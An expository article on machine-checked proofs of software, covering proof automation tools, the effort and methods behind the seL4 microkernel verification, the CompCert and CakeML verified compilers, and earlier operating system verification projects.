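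Nitpick can also handle statements that Isabelle can't run as programs. It assumes a small number of objects and translates the search for a counterexample into a problem for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Suppose a user claims that every symmetric and transitive relation is reflexive. A search with one object, a, is enough to refute this. The only unknown is whether a is related to itself. If it isn't, the relation is symmetric and transitive, because there are no related pairs to check, but it isn't reflexive.

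Neither tool can create a theorem. If Nitpick finds no counterexample among small cases, the user still has to prove the statement.

### Which tools existed in time?

Many of these tools are younger than the proofs of seL4 and CompCert:

| Tool | Available from |
|---|---|
| Conditional rewriting in Edinburgh LCF | by the end of the 1970s |
| Isabelle's automatic proofs about sets | by 1988 |
| Linear arithmetic in many provers | by about 1995 |
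| Quickcheck for Isabelle | 2004 |
| Sledgehammer | February 2007 (test version), November 2007 (release) |
| Reducing the number of facts in Sledgehammer | March 2009 |
| Nitpick | 2009 (add-on), December 2009 (part of Isabelle) |
| Isabelle's `smt` method | December 2009 |
| SMT solvers in Sledgehammer | about 2011 |
| Hammer for HOL4 | 2015 |
| CoqHammer | 2018 (main paper) |

The seL4 team published their proof in 2009. They could have used the simplifier, the classical reasoner and arithmetic procedures throughout the project, but Sledgehammer only in its last two years or so. Nitpick and the `smt` method came too late to make much difference. Leroy had no tool like Sledgehammer when he proved CompCert correct in Coq.

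## What did the seL4 proof take from Isabelle, and what had to be built?

The seL4 team began the main proof in 2005, after a short pilot. Isabelle/HOL gave them a logic, a simplifier and libraries of basic mathematics, but it could not read their C code. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, they finished on July 29, 2009, when they removed the last "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in an Isabelle script. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, about 9 of which went into tools and libraries that Isabelle lacked.

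### Three descriptions and two theorems

The team wrote the abstract specification by hand, in 4,900 lines of Isabelle. The executable specification started as a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language. The developers could run programs on the prototype using simulated hardware. A translator turned its 5,700 lines into 13,000 lines of Isabelle definitions. The developers then rewrote the prototype by hand in C, partly because Haskell programs need a runtime system, which is much larger than seL4 and would have needed its own proof. The team did not have to trust the translator, because the final theorem relates only the C code and the abstract specification.

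This theorem follows from two proofs that connect the three descriptions. The design proof shows that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and the C proof shows that the C code refines the executable one.

The scheduler illustrates how the design proof works. In simplified form, its two versions look like this:

```
abstract      either  pick any ready thread and switch to it
              or      switch to the idle thread

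executable    for each priority p, from the highest to the lowest:
                  for each thread t in queue p:
                      if t is ready, switch to t and stop
                      otherwise, remove t from queue p
              switch to the idle thread
```

The step-by-step method of matching related states is called forward simulation. In this example, two states are related if they contain the same threads and the same thread is running. The abstract state has no queues. Suppose queue 5 contains a blocked thread A and a ready thread B, and queue 3 contains a ready thread C. The executable scheduler removes A from its queue and switches to B. The abstract scheduler may pick B or C, so it can match this step by picking B. B is then running in both states, and they are still related. If no thread is ready, both schedulers switch to the idle thread.

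If a programmer had left out the readiness test, the executable scheduler would have switched to A. The abstract scheduler has no step that does this, so the proof would have failed.

The abstract scheduler may also choose the idle thread even when other threads are ready. A kernel that always did so would be useless, but it would satisfy this part of the specification. Klein and colleagues left the scheduling policy open on purpose, which later made it harder to prove that seL4 keeps information confidential.

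The proof has to use a single relation to cover all the other kernel operations and anything that programs might do between them. The team modelled a program as able to make any change to the memory it can access, so the theorem also holds for malicious programs.

### Why it is safe to delete an object

A program on seL4 can use a kernel object, such as a thread or a page table, only if it holds a capability, which is an unforgeable reference to the object with access rights. A program that holds a capability for a block of free memory can turn part of the block into a new object, then later delete the object and reuse the memory. This would be dangerous if another object still pointed to the old one, because the kernel might then treat a page table as a thread. Searching the whole memory for such pointers would be slow, so seL4 keeps a tree that records which capability each capability came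 from. It can then check that a block is free by looking at one pointer, which shows whether the block's capability has any descendants.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, outline why this check is enough. Slightly simplified, the argument uses these invariants:

1. If an object contains references to other objects, a capability for it exists somewhere.
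2. Every capability for an object inside a block descends from the block's own capability.
3. If object x refers to object y, then y contains a reference that leads back to x.

Suppose the block's capability has no descendants. By invariant 2, there are no capabilities for objects in the block, so by invariant 1 those objects contain no references. If some object x elsewhere pointed to an object y in the block, then by invariant 3, y would contain a reference leading back to x. Since y contains no references, there is no such x, and the kernel can reuse the memory.

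The team also had to prove that deletion, and every other operation, preserves these invariants. They proved more than 150 invariants, many of which depend on each other. This took about 80% of the effort of the design proof. The C proof took less effort because their method let them use these results without proving new invariants about the C code.

### What Isabelle lacked

Isabelle supplied the prover kernel, the simplifier, the classical reasoner, the arithmetic procedures and the packages for defining types and functions. Michael Norrish, a member of the team, brought his doctoral work at Cambridge, which defined the meaning of C programs in HOL. Klein thought the definition came close to covering the full language. The team also used Simpl, a small programming language that Norbert Schirmer had defined in Isabelle/HOL, with rules for reasoning about its programs.

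The seL4 team still needed a translator from C to Isabelle. Unlike the Haskell translator, it had to be correct, because a mistake would mean the theorem was about a different program. The translator accepts a large part of C but excludes some features that complicate proofs, such as `goto` and calls through function pointers. It also doesn't allow a program to take the address of a local variable. If it did, the assignment `*p = 5` could change a local variable `x` whenever `p` pointed to it. With the restriction, a proof can rely on local variables staying the same when the program writes through a pointer.

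Harvey Tuch's memory model deals with the other things a write through a pointer can change. At its lowest level, memory is a function from addresses to bytes. A 32-bit number at address 1000 takes up bytes 1000 to 1003, so writing another at address 1002 would overwrite half of it. Working only at this level, the team would have had to rule out such overlaps at every write. Tuch derived a simpler view for code that respects C's types. In this view, threads and page tables are in separate memories, so a write to a thread can't change a page table. The team could go back to the byte level for code that breaks the type rules, such as the code that turns free memory into objects.

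The abstract and executable specifications are in a form called the state monad. A program in this form is a function that takes a state and returns all possible outcomes, each with a result and a new state, plus a flag that shows whether the program can fail. "Pick any ready thread" has one outcome for each ready thread. The team developed a refinement calculus, a set of rules for comparing such programs piece by piece. Leaving out the preconditions, one of the rules is:

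```
if    A corresponds to A'
and   B(x) corresponds to B'(x') whenever x and x' are matching results
then  "x ← A; B(x)" corresponds to "x' ← A'; B'(x')"
```

In the scheduler, A and A' choose a thread, and B and B' switch to it. Rules like this one let the team combine proofs about small functions into proofs about the functions that call them.

They also needed libraries about machine words and a tool for data that C programmers pack into a few bits. The tool takes a short description of the layout and generates the C code, its specification in Isabelle and the proof that they agree. Keeping the proof in order also took some programming. Klein recalls that no one on the team could keep all 200,000 lines in their head. In *Challenges and Experiences in Managing Large-Scale Proofs*, Bourke, Daum and colleagues describe Levity, a tool that moves lemmas to the files where they belong.

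It is hard to tell how much Sledgehammer contributed. Its first release, with the unsound translation, came out around the time the team finished the design proof for an early, limited version of seL4 and moved on to the full one. Paulson calls that release "a mess". Somebody on the project probably knew the tool well, since the 2014 paper thanks a Jia Meng, and Isabelle's Sledgehammer page credits a Jia Meng with work on it. The proof scripts don't show how much it was used, because a user could also have typed the `metis` calls that Sledgehammer produces. Klein and colleagues describe their method as "almost exclusively" interactive. *Selene* (2024), a seL4-based benchmark for language models, notes that seL4's proofs are often plain lists of tactics. Sledgehammer may have saved some work on small lemmas, but there is no sign that the project depended on it.

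### Where the person-years went

The 2014 paper breaks down the effort as follows:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing seL4, in Haskell and C | 2.2 |
| General frameworks, tools and libraries | 9 |
| The two specifications in Isabelle | 0.5 |
| Design proof | 8 |
| C proof | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

Other accounts give a total of 25 person-years. In *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, this total covers design, documentation, code and proof. In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, Klein gives 25 person-years for the verification, including exploratory work and models that the team later abandoned. The abandoned work probably explains most of the difference from 22.7, although the two accounts differ on whether the 25 includes writing the kernel.

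Klein and colleagues estimated that verifying a similar kernel would take them 6 person-years. They would not have to repeat the 9 person-years of work on tools, and experience would reduce the other 11 to 6. Klein's own paper gives a more cautious estimate of 8 to 10 person-years for the same team. A new team would presumably need longer.

Lines of proof understate the work of building tools, which took more than 40% of the effort but account for less than a fifth of the lines. Of the 200,000 lines, the design proof has about 110,000 and the C proof 55,000, which leaves some 35,000 for frameworks, libraries and automatically generated proofs.

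The whole project cost $362 per line of C code. The team compared this with the usual cost of certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. The 2009 paper gave that cost as $10,000 per line, which the 2014 paper corrects to $1,000, calling the error an "embarrassing typo". seL4 therefore cost just over a third as much per line. Klein concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair, because certification is mostly about security and involves more than verification.

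### Bugs and the cost of change

The design proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Roughly half fixed bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. Some of the bugs were design errors, such as an operation failing to check its input or breaking an invariant halfway through.

The 144 defects the C proof found were shallower. None involved a wrong algorithm, because the C programmers had worked from a detailed design the team had already verified. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or places that someone had forgotten to update. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active. Most of the code tested for this value, but one line tested for zero. Many of the bugs found by the two proofs, including simple slips, could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

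Once a proof exists, every change to the kernel may require a change to the proof:

| Change | Size | Cost of proving it |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimization | about a day's work | 2–3 days |
| System call that combines existing ones | a day's work | under a week |
| Faster route for common messages | 287 lines of C | 5 person-months |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the Haskell code changed, 37% added | 1.5–2 person-years |
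| Reply capabilities | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |

A small change to a kernel can require a lot of proof work, as happened when seL4 added reply capabilities. A reply capability lets a program answer one message. The kernel creates it when the message arrives and deletes it after use. Creating and deleting capabilities is safe only under many conditions, and until then seL4 had done it only in a few carefully controlled places. The team now had to prove those conditions in many new places. Some turned out to be false, so the team had to change invariants and prove the new versions for the whole kernel.

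But the proof also made some later work easier. In one case, the team knew from an invariant that most of a 20-line optimization was unnecessary, and reduced it to a single line. When refinement preserved a security property, the team only had to prove it for the abstract specification. Proving integrity, which means that a program can't change data without permission, took 7.4 person-months this way. Klein and colleagues estimated that a direct proof about the C code would have taken ten times as long.

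Proving confidentiality, which means that one program's secrets can't leak to another, took 40.7 person-months because refinement does not automatically preserve it. The abstract scheduler may pick any ready thread, so C code that picked thread A when a secret bit was 0 and thread B when it was 1 would still refine it. But anyone who could see which thread was running would learn the bit. The team had to remove such free choices from the abstract specification and update the existing proofs, which took 18.5 of the 40.7 person-months.

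### From C to machine code

The 2009 theorem assumed that the compiler GCC translates seL4 correctly. Switching to the verified compiler CompCert would not have been enough to remove this assumption. CompCert could compile seL4 after minor changes, and the team easily fixed an initial kernel crash caused by linker instructions that relied on details of GCC. But CompCert's theorem covers only programs that follow the C standard, which seL4 deliberately breaks, for instance by converting integers to pointers in the code for page tables. Somebody would also have had to prove that CompCert's definition of C in Coq agrees with seL4's in Isabelle.

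The team kept GCC and checked its output one function at a time. They started in HOL4, with a model of the ARM processor by Anthony Fox and Magnus Myreen, who had tested it extensively against real hardware. Myreen's decompiler turns a function's machine code into a definition in higher-order logic and proves that the two agree. Because HOL4 and Isabelle have nearly the same logic, the team could transfer this definition to Isabelle automatically. Another tool converts it and the C version into the same simple graph language, and SMT solvers check that the machine code does only what the C code allows.

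For example, a compiler may replace division of an unsigned number by 2 with a one-bit shift, and a solver can confirm that these agree. The tool first tries Z3, which is fast, and then Sonolar, which is slower but better with memory and machine words. To handle loops, it looks for points where the two versions can be lined up and uses induction over the visits to those points. The solvers also use the invariants from the earlier proof to establish which pointers are valid, even where the C code breaks the standard.

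This work took about two person-years. At GCC's lower optimization level, `-O1`, the check succeeded for every function in the original proof except those that control the hardware directly, which the team had already assumed to be correct. At `-O2`, the usual level, it had succeeded for 214 of 266 functions by 2014. System calls were typically 15% to 25% slower at `-O1` than at `-O2`. The team found no compiler bugs, only small differences between their interpretation of C and the way GCC compiles it.

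Isabelle's kernel does not check the solvers' answers, so the result is not a theorem in the LCF sense. Users have to trust the solvers and the graph tool instead of GCC. This is a large improvement because an error in the tool would matter only if it hid a real difference between the two versions of seL4.

The team later did the same for 64-bit RISC-V processors. This was harder because the number of states the solvers may have to consider grows exponentially with the word size, according to *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, a post on Gernot Heiser's blog microkerneldude.

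### Keeping the proof up to date

The proofs and specifications grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to 480,000 in 2014. They had reached a million by the time they covered three processor architectures, according to *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification*. *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics* (Heiser 2026) puts them at well over a million. A server rechecks the proofs after each change to the code, so the team can see at once which need repair.

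*Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) dates the main extensions after 32-bit Arm in 2009 to 2018 for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, 2020 for RISC-V and 2024 for 64-bit Arm. The paper also shows the risk of relying on a tool that may stop being maintained. In 2011, researchers used a program called Chronos to calculate upper limits on how long seL4's operations take. By about 2017, nobody was maintaining Chronos, sound data on instruction times was no longer available, and nobody could reproduce the analysis. Sillitoe was reviving it for RISC-V in 2026.

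The largest recent addition to seL4 is support for strict limits on the processor time each program gets, which cars and aircraft need when critical and less critical software share a processor. It required changes throughout the kernel. Heiser expected it to be verified in 2027, but Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, finished the functional correctness proof for RISC-V in 2026. The proof for 64-bit Arm was not yet finished. Proofcraft also proved confidentiality that year for the standard version of seL4 on 64-bit Arm.

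The proofs still apply only to seL4 running on a single processor core. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, they also exclude start-up code, debugging features and the hardware that controls devices' access to memory. Even within an architecture, a proof for one circuit board does not automatically carry over to another. *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein 2025) lists five RISC-V platforms that seL4 runs on, only one of which had a proof in 2024. Klein was working in a program of the US defense research agency DARPA to make such proofs easier to extend.

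In the second half of 2026, the developers released seL4 17.0.0 after auditing code that the proofs don't cover. Anthropic had reported several of the issues they fixed, some in unverified versions of seL4 and others in unproved parts of the verified versions.

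## What did the compilers CompCert and CakeML take from Coq and HOL4?

Researchers have been proving compilers correct since 1967, so compilers allow a comparison between provers of different ages. The theorem has always been roughly that the compiled code gives the same results as the source program. Over time, the languages became larger and machines checked a larger share of the proof.

### The first compiler proofs

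The first proof, on paper, was by McCarthy and Painter (1967), in *Correctness of a Compiler for Arithmetic Expressions*. Their source language had only constants, variables and addition. Their target machine did its arithmetic in one special register, the accumulator, and could save intermediate results in numbered registers. The compiler kept track of t, the number of the first free register. For x + (y + 2) it produced this code:

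```
load x
sto  t        save x in register t
load y
sto  t+1      save y in register t+1
li   2        put 2 in the accumulator
add  t+1      y + 2
add  t        x + (y + 2)
```

If the compiler had used register t for both saved values, the code would have overwritten x with y, and the result would have been 2y + 2. The theorem therefore has two parts: the accumulator ends up with the value of the expression, and no register below t changes. The proof is by induction on the expression. For a sum, the second part guarantees that x is still in register t when the last instruction reads it, because the compiler used t + 1 in place of t for the second operand.

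McCarthy and Painter meant this as a prototype. Their goal was for computers to check proofs about compilers that people actually use.

In 1972, Milner and Weyhrauch repeated the proof in Stanford LCF as part of a larger one, for a source language that also had assignments, conditionals and loops. They split the larger proof into eleven subgoals, and the machine checked seven, according to Cohn (1979) in *Machine Assisted Proofs of Recursion Implementation*. They concluded that complete compiler proofs were feasible, but only with a better LCF. Gordon (2015) points out in *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* that Stanford LCF stored the whole proof in the computer's memory, which was about 1 MB.

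Cohn had a better version of LCF, Edinburgh LCF, and used it to finish a proof for a similar language. She used a compiler described by a researcher named Russell, whose own proof on paper turned out to be wrong. But the compiler she verified left out arithmetic expressions and the generation of new labels, which had complicated earlier proofs. She also proved a compiler correct for a language with recursive procedures, but only on paper, and outlined how LCF might check the proof.

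### The same theorem as an exercise

Students now prove a version of the 1967 theorem in Coq. It uses a stack instead of an accumulator, so the compiler doesn't need to number registers:

```
Inductive exp   := Num (n : nat) | Var (x : string) | Plus (a b : exp).
Inductive instr := Push (n : nat) | Load (x : string) | Add.
```

Fixpoint compile (e : exp) : list instr :=
  match e with
  | Num n    => [Push n]
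  | Var x    => [Load x]
  | Plus a b => compile a ++ compile b ++ [Add]
  end.
```

`Push` and `Load` put a number on top of the stack, and `Add` replaces the top two numbers with their sum. The expression x + 3 compiles to `Load x`, `Push 3`, `Add`. If x is 4, the stack goes from [] to [4], then [3, 4], then [7].

The obvious theorem is that running the code for e on an empty stack leaves only the value of e. Induction fails on this statement. When the code for a + b gets to b, the value of a is already on the stack, so an assumption about empty stacks doesn't apply. Blazy (2023), in *Verified compilation*, proves a more general statement instead:

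```
for every stack,   run s stack (compile e) = eval s e :: stack
```

Here `s` gives the values of the variables, and `::` puts an element on top of a stack. For a + b, the code for a adds its value to the stack. The assumption about b holds for every stack, including this longer one, so the code for b adds the second value. `Add` then combines them. In compiler proofs, the user typically has to find a statement strong enough for the induction, because the prover can't. *Compiling a 50-Year Journey* (Hutton and Bahr, 2017) shows that, in this example, one can also calculate the compiler from its specification.

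### CompCert's chain of languages

C has loops that may never end, pointers and undefined operations, and real processors have few registers. CompCert deals with these difficulties one at a time. The 2009 version had 14 passes, which took a program through these languages:

| Language | What the compiler has done by this point |
|---|---|
| Clight | Parsed the C program and moved side effects out of expressions |
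| C#minor | Chosen between integer, pointer and floating-point operations; simplified loops |
| Cminor | Taken local variables out of memory if no pointer can reach them |
| CminorSel | Selected operations that the processor offers |
| RTL | Split expressions into single instructions and optimized them |
| LTL | Assigned variables to registers or stack slots |
| LTLin | Arranged the instructions in a list with labels and jumps |
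| Linear | Added moves between registers and stack, and around function calls |
| Mach | Fixed the layout of each function's part of the stack |
| PPC | Produced PowerPC assembly |

Leroy describes CompCert's compilation methods as textbook material from the early 1990s. The compiler is unusual in using so many languages, many of which differ only slightly. He found it easier to define each variation separately than to treat it as a subset of a larger language. The proofs of the passes are independent, and if each pass preserves a program's behavior, so does the whole chain. Each pass took 1,500 to 3,000 lines of Coq.

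### What the theorem has to allow

Requiring the compiled code to have exactly the same possible behaviors as the source would be too strict. In an example from Blazy, a variable x starts at 0. The function f adds 1 to x, g subtracts 1 from x, and each returns the new value. C doesn't fix the order in which f() + g() calls the two functions. If f runs first, the sum is 1 + 0 = 1, and if g runs first, it is −1 + 0 = −1. A compiler chooses one order, so the compiled code has fewer possible behaviors than the source. Compilers may also remove errors, for example by deleting a division by zero whose result is never used.

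What users need is that if the source program never does anything undefined, every behavior of the compiled code is a permitted behavior of the source. This is refinement, as in seL4. Leroy proved the opposite direction, that the compiled code has the behavior of the source, because he could do this by induction on the source program's execution. The two directions are equivalent if both programs are deterministic. Suppose the source has behavior B. Then the compiled code has behavior B too, and since it can only have one, it does nothing else. (In later versions, C's evaluation order is left open, and the step that fixes it needs a direct proof of refinement.)

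For each pass, the proof relates the states of the source and compiled programs and matches their steps, much like the seL4 proof. One source step may correspond to several compiled steps or to none. Without a limit on steps that match none, a compiler that wrongly deleted an infinite loop that does nothing could be proved correct, because the states would stay related even though the source program runs forever and the compiled one stops. CompCert's proofs therefore attach a natural number to each source state, which must decrease whenever a source step has no counterpart. A natural number can't decrease forever, so if the source program never stops, the compiled program must keep taking steps too.

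The states also include memory. CompCert models it as a collection of separate blocks, and a pointer is a pair of a block and an offset in bytes. In C, each variable has its own block, and adding 4 to a pointer changes only the offset, so a write to one variable can't affect another. Compilation reduces the number of blocks, because variables move into registers or share a function's part of the stack. The proof has to map old blocks to positions in the new ones and show that loads and stores still give the same results. CompCert's theorem didn't suit seL4's code for page tables because, in this model, an ordinary integer such as 4096 doesn't identify a block.

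### Proving a pass or checking its output

The pass from RTL to LTL assigns variables to registers. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, illustrates it with a loop that adds up the numbers in a table. Here is the body of the loop before and after the pass:

```
a = i << 2              r4 = r3 << 2
b = load(tbl, a)        r4 = load(r1, r4)
c = float(b)            f2 = float(r4)
s = s + c               f1 = f1 + f2
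i = i + 1               r3 = r3 + 1
```

The variables a and b share register r4. This is safe because the program doesn't use a again after the second line. A variable is live at a point in the program if the program may still use its current value. The relation between states requires only live variables to have the same values as their registers. If it required this of all variables, the proof would fail after the second line, where r4 contains the value of b instead of a.

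CompCert chooses registers by building a graph that connects two variables if they can't share a register. It then gives connected variables different "colors", which stand for registers or stack slots. Finding the best coloring is computationally hard, so compilers use complicated heuristics. Leroy wrote CompCert's heuristic in ordinary OCaml and didn't prove anything about it. Instead, a small Coq program, which is trivial to prove correct, checks each connection and stops the compilation if both variables have the same color. The check works like an LCF kernel, since a bug in the heuristic can make compilation fail but can't produce wrong code.

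Leroy (2014), in *Compiler verification for fun and profit*, compares four ways to verify register allocation:

| What the Coq proof covers | Lines of Coq | Can compilation fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything but the coloring, plus a checker for colorings | 2,600 | Yes |
| Everything, including the coloring heuristic | 12,000 | No |
| Only a checker that compares the code before and after the pass | 800 | Yes |
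| Everything but some decisions, which a verified coloring program takes as advice | 2,800 | No |

The third design is the smallest and the most flexible, since it accepts the output of any allocator, including ones that move a variable between registers during its lifetime. CompCert 2.0 adopted a checked allocator in 2013. The disadvantage is that the check adds time to every compilation.

### What Coq supplied

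Leroy wrote CompCert as Coq functions, so he could reason about them directly, by induction and simplification. The seL4 team, by contrast, had to translate their C code into Isabelle before they could prove anything about it. Coq functions can't update data in place, as most textbook algorithms do, so Leroy used balanced trees, which allow efficient updates without changing the old version. Several compiler passes use the same solver for data-flow equations, which had to be proved correct only once.

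Coq's inductive definitions let him describe programming languages by rules, as researchers do on paper. Here is a simplified rule for loops, where (c, s) ⇒ s′ means that command c turns state s into s′:

```
if   b is true in s1,
     (c, s1) ⇒ s2   and   (while b do c, s2) ⇒ s3
then (while b do c, s1) ⇒ s3
```

Coq rejects a recursive function that runs a program to its final state, because some loops never finish. It accepts the same definition written as inference rules, under which an infinite loop has no final state. But a program that crashes has no final state either, and a compiler proof needs to distinguish the two cases. CompCert now defines its languages by rules for single steps, which make that distinction possible.

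The third contribution was extraction, which turned the Coq functions into an OCaml program. Sandrine Blazy, who worked on CompCert with Leroy, told Kamburjan (2024), in *On Mechanized Semantics for Verified Compilation*, that when the project began extraction was brand new and "not usable on our compiler at all". The team also had to write some induction principles by hand, and Coq lacked libraries for efficient data structures, which other people later developed. About 10,000 of the 42,000 lines in the 2009 version were shared foundations, such as machine integers and the memory model. Coq was still maturing in the mid-2000s, partly while the team was using it.

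Its automation was also modest. There were procedures for equations and simple arithmetic, but people had to enter most of the proof as tactics.

### Size, effort and bugs

Published figures for CompCert differ mainly because the compiler kept growing:

| Year | Lines of Coq | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 42,000 | about 3 |
| 2011 | 50,000 | 4 |
| 2014 | 100,000 | 6 |

In 2009, 76% of CompCert's lines were proof, 14% were the compiler itself and 10% defined the languages. By 2014 the compiler had about 15,000 lines, which Leroy thought equalled about 60,000 lines of Java. The 2009 count leaves out comments and blank lines, but Leroy doesn't specify in his later talks how he counts.

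CompCert took much less effort than seL4, but we can infer little about Coq and Isabelle from the comparison. Leroy could choose the language and the algorithms and write the compiler together with its proof. A compiler also has a simple specification, whereas the seL4 team had to find and prove more than 150 invariants about their own design.

Leroy considered the definitions of C and PowerPC the most delicate part of what users still have to trust, and thought Coq itself was probably the least worrying. To test the definition of C, the CompCert team wrote an interpreter that follows it. The interpreter stops with an error if, for example, a program reads beyond the end of an array, whereas the compiled code would usually print a meaningless number.

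The developers of Csmith tested CompCert for about six CPU-years. In a passage Leroy quotes, they report that the early 2011 development version was the only compiler in which they couldn't find wrong-code errors, and that they found none of the optimization bugs they had found in every other compiler. They did find errors outside the proof, including some in the unverified front end. CompCert also generated an instruction whose offset was too large for its 16-bit field. The formal definition of PowerPC assembly didn't include this limit, so the error didn't contradict the correctness theorem. The assembler rejected the code.

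According to CompCert's release notes, the verified part grew to include floating-point arithmetic in 2012, a parser in 2014, a type checker in 2015 and bit fields in 2021. The unverified front end still had minor problems, which a 2023 release fixed.

In 2011 and 2014, Leroy called the verification of a real compiler feasible "within the limitations of today's proof assistants". He wanted more automation, but thought that compilers were probably beyond the reach of fully automatic tools and "a very good match" for interactive ones. Blazy agreed in 2024, explaining that a compiler proof may need extra data structures, which someone has to invent, just to keep track of its invariants. She also wanted a way to change how a concept is represented without proving all its lemmas again.

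### CompCert in aircraft

In 2009, on a small set of programs, code compiled by CompCert ran 7% slower than code compiled by GCC at `-O1` and 12% slower than at `-O2`. This gap matters less in aviation, because manufacturers often turned off all optimizations so that engineers could compare the assembly code with the source by hand. In tests on flight control software, most of CompCert's improvement over the previous setup came from register allocation, which that setup didn't do.

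CompCert now compiles almost all of C for ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86 processors. Version 3.16 appeared in September 2025 and version 3.17 in February 2026. In March 2026 the project announced that CompCert had been qualified for a computer in ATR 42 and 72 passenger aircraft. For the first time, a manufacturer could count its use as evidence towards certifying critical flight software. The company AbsInt, which sells CompCert, did most of the qualification work with guidance from Airbus. When Blazy discussed the project in 2024, loop optimizations were still hard to prove correct, and nobody had a practical way to verify a compiler for C programs whose threads share memory under the rules of the 2011 standard.

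### CakeML compiles itself inside HOL4

CompCert's theorem is about functions in Coq, but people run machine code that Coq's extraction and the OCaml compiler produce from those functions. A bug in either tool could make the machine code behave differently from the functions. In 2009, Leroy's group was already looking for a way to close this gap. Ramana Kumar, Magnus Myreen, Michael Norrish and Scott Owens closed it for a dialect of ML with CakeML, which they presented in 2014. Norrish and Myreen had both contributed to the seL4 proofs.

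Kumar's paper *CakeML* lists recursive data types, pattern matching, exceptions and modules among the language's features and notes its many similarities to HOL. These similarities matter because the team wrote the compiler as a function in HOL4's logic and then needed the same function as a CakeML program. They used a tool that translates HOL functions into CakeML and proves that each translated function computes the same results as the original. Users have to trust Coq's extraction but not this tool, because HOL4's kernel checks the tool's proofs.

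The compiler could then compile itself. In outline, the argument has four steps:

```
1.  for every CakeML program p, the machine code compile(p) behaves like p
2.  the CakeML program C computes the function compile
3.  compile(C) = M, where M is a particular sequence of bytes
4.  the machine code M computes the function compile
```

CakeML's translation tool produces a CakeML program C and a theorem that C computes the HOL4 function `compile`. HOL4 then calculates compile(C) inside the logic, which proves that the result is the machine code M. The compiler's correctness theorem, applied to C, shows that M behaves like C and therefore also computes `compile`. This final theorem is about the bytes that the processor runs, but it still depends on HOL4, the hardware, and the formal definitions of CakeML and the machine code.

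The CakeML proof also had to cover things that CompCert didn't need. C leaves memory management to the programmer, but ML programs rely on a garbage collector to reclaim memory they no longer need. Leroy's 2014 talk lists this kind of run-time system as a disadvantage of such languages for compiler verification. The CakeML team verified a garbage collector, arithmetic on integers of any size, a parser, type inference, and an interactive loop that reads a piece of program, compiles it, runs it and prints the result.

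CakeML treats infinite loops differently from CompCert. Its definition gives each program a counter that goes down as the program runs, and a program that uses up the counter stops with a "timeout". A program runs forever if it times out however high the counter starts. Since every run with a counter ends, one induction can cover both terminating and non-terminating programs.

Other projects now build on CakeML. Its back end also compiles PureCake, a language similar to Haskell, and Pancake, a small language for writing device drivers that seL4 researchers are helping to develop. Candle uses CakeML to implement an LCF-style prover, which was ML's original purpose.

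## How did projects fare with weaker tools, or tools of another kind?

seL4 and CompCert both used LCF-style provers, but two successes can't show how much the provers mattered. Other teams had tried to verify operating systems before such provers were mature. Later teams verified large programs with tools that have no small prover kernel at all, and one well-funded project used Isabelle and did not reach its goal on schedule.

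### Two operating systems of the 1970s

UCLA Secure Unix resembled seL4 in its target and its method. The team wanted a PDP-11/45 kernel that provided threads, capabilities, memory pages and device access, and left policy to the programs above it. They described it at four levels, from a model of access control down to Pascal code. Klein points out that they connected the levels by refinement, although they didn't use the word.

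*Specification and Verification of the UCLA Unix Security Kernel* (Walker, Kemmerer and Popek, 1980) reports that after four to five person-years, the team had completed about 90% of the specifications and 20% of the code proofs. They found the code proofs painful and tedious, and advised others to wait for more effective machine aids. Their tool, XIVUS, did not support pointers, so they wrote the kernel in a simplified Pascal without them. In some cases the system ran ten times slower than standard Unix, which the team attributed to a compiler that didn't optimize and the time spent switching between programs, not to the verification.

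This is good evidence that tools were the obstacle, because the method later worked for seL4. But the UCLA project also took less than a quarter of the effort that seL4 did, and a better tool might not have made up for the difference in effort. However, the seL4 team estimated that, with their tools already built, they could verify another kernel in 6 person-years, which is not much more than the UCLA project took.

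The Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS), which the research institute SRI began to design in 1973, was more ambitious. It had 17 layers, the lowest meant to be hardware. Its designers specified each layer in a formal language called SPECIAL, which made some properties easy to argue for. For example, only two instructions could create a capability. One made a capability with a new identifier, and the other copied an existing capability, possibly with fewer rights. If the hardware offers no other way to write a capability, no program can forge one.

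*PSOS Revisited* (Neumann and Feiertag, 2003) states that the project carried out only some simple illustrative proofs and that it would be wrong to call PSOS a proven system. Nobody attempted the code proofs, so we can't tell from PSOS whether the tools of the time could have handled them. The project did lead to better tools. According to Klein, later work on PSOS contributed to PVS. Heiser notes in *It's time for truly secure operating systems* that, half a century later, the original goal of a provably secure operating system has still not been met, and there is only a verified kernel.

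Early tools could handle fairly large programs. *The Proof of a Distributed System in Gypsy* reports the first major trial of Gypsy, a language and proof system from Austin, Texas. The program was an interface between a computer and the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and had 4,211 lines of code, about half as many as seL4. But line count is a poor measure of how hard a kernel is to verify, because a kernel's parts share so much data. The UCLA team were surprised by how closely their data structures depended on each other, and the seL4 team later had to prove more than 150 invariants for the same reason.

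### A complete stack in the Boyer–Moore prover

William Bevier completed the first full proof of an operating system kernel in 1987, for a very small kernel called KIT. He used the Boyer–Moore prover, also known as Nqthm, which is not LCF-style. Its users state lemmas instead of writing tactics, and the prover tries to prove each lemma by simplification and induction. If it succeeds, it can use the lemma as a rewrite rule in later proofs. For a hard proof, the user has to come up with the right intermediate lemmas. The prover itself has no small kernel, so users have to trust the whole program.

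KIT has about 300 machine instructions. It shares a processor among a fixed number of tasks, passes one-word messages between them and handles input and output. *Kit* (Bevier, 1988) describes a proof that each task behaves as if it had its own machine and communicates with the others only as specified.

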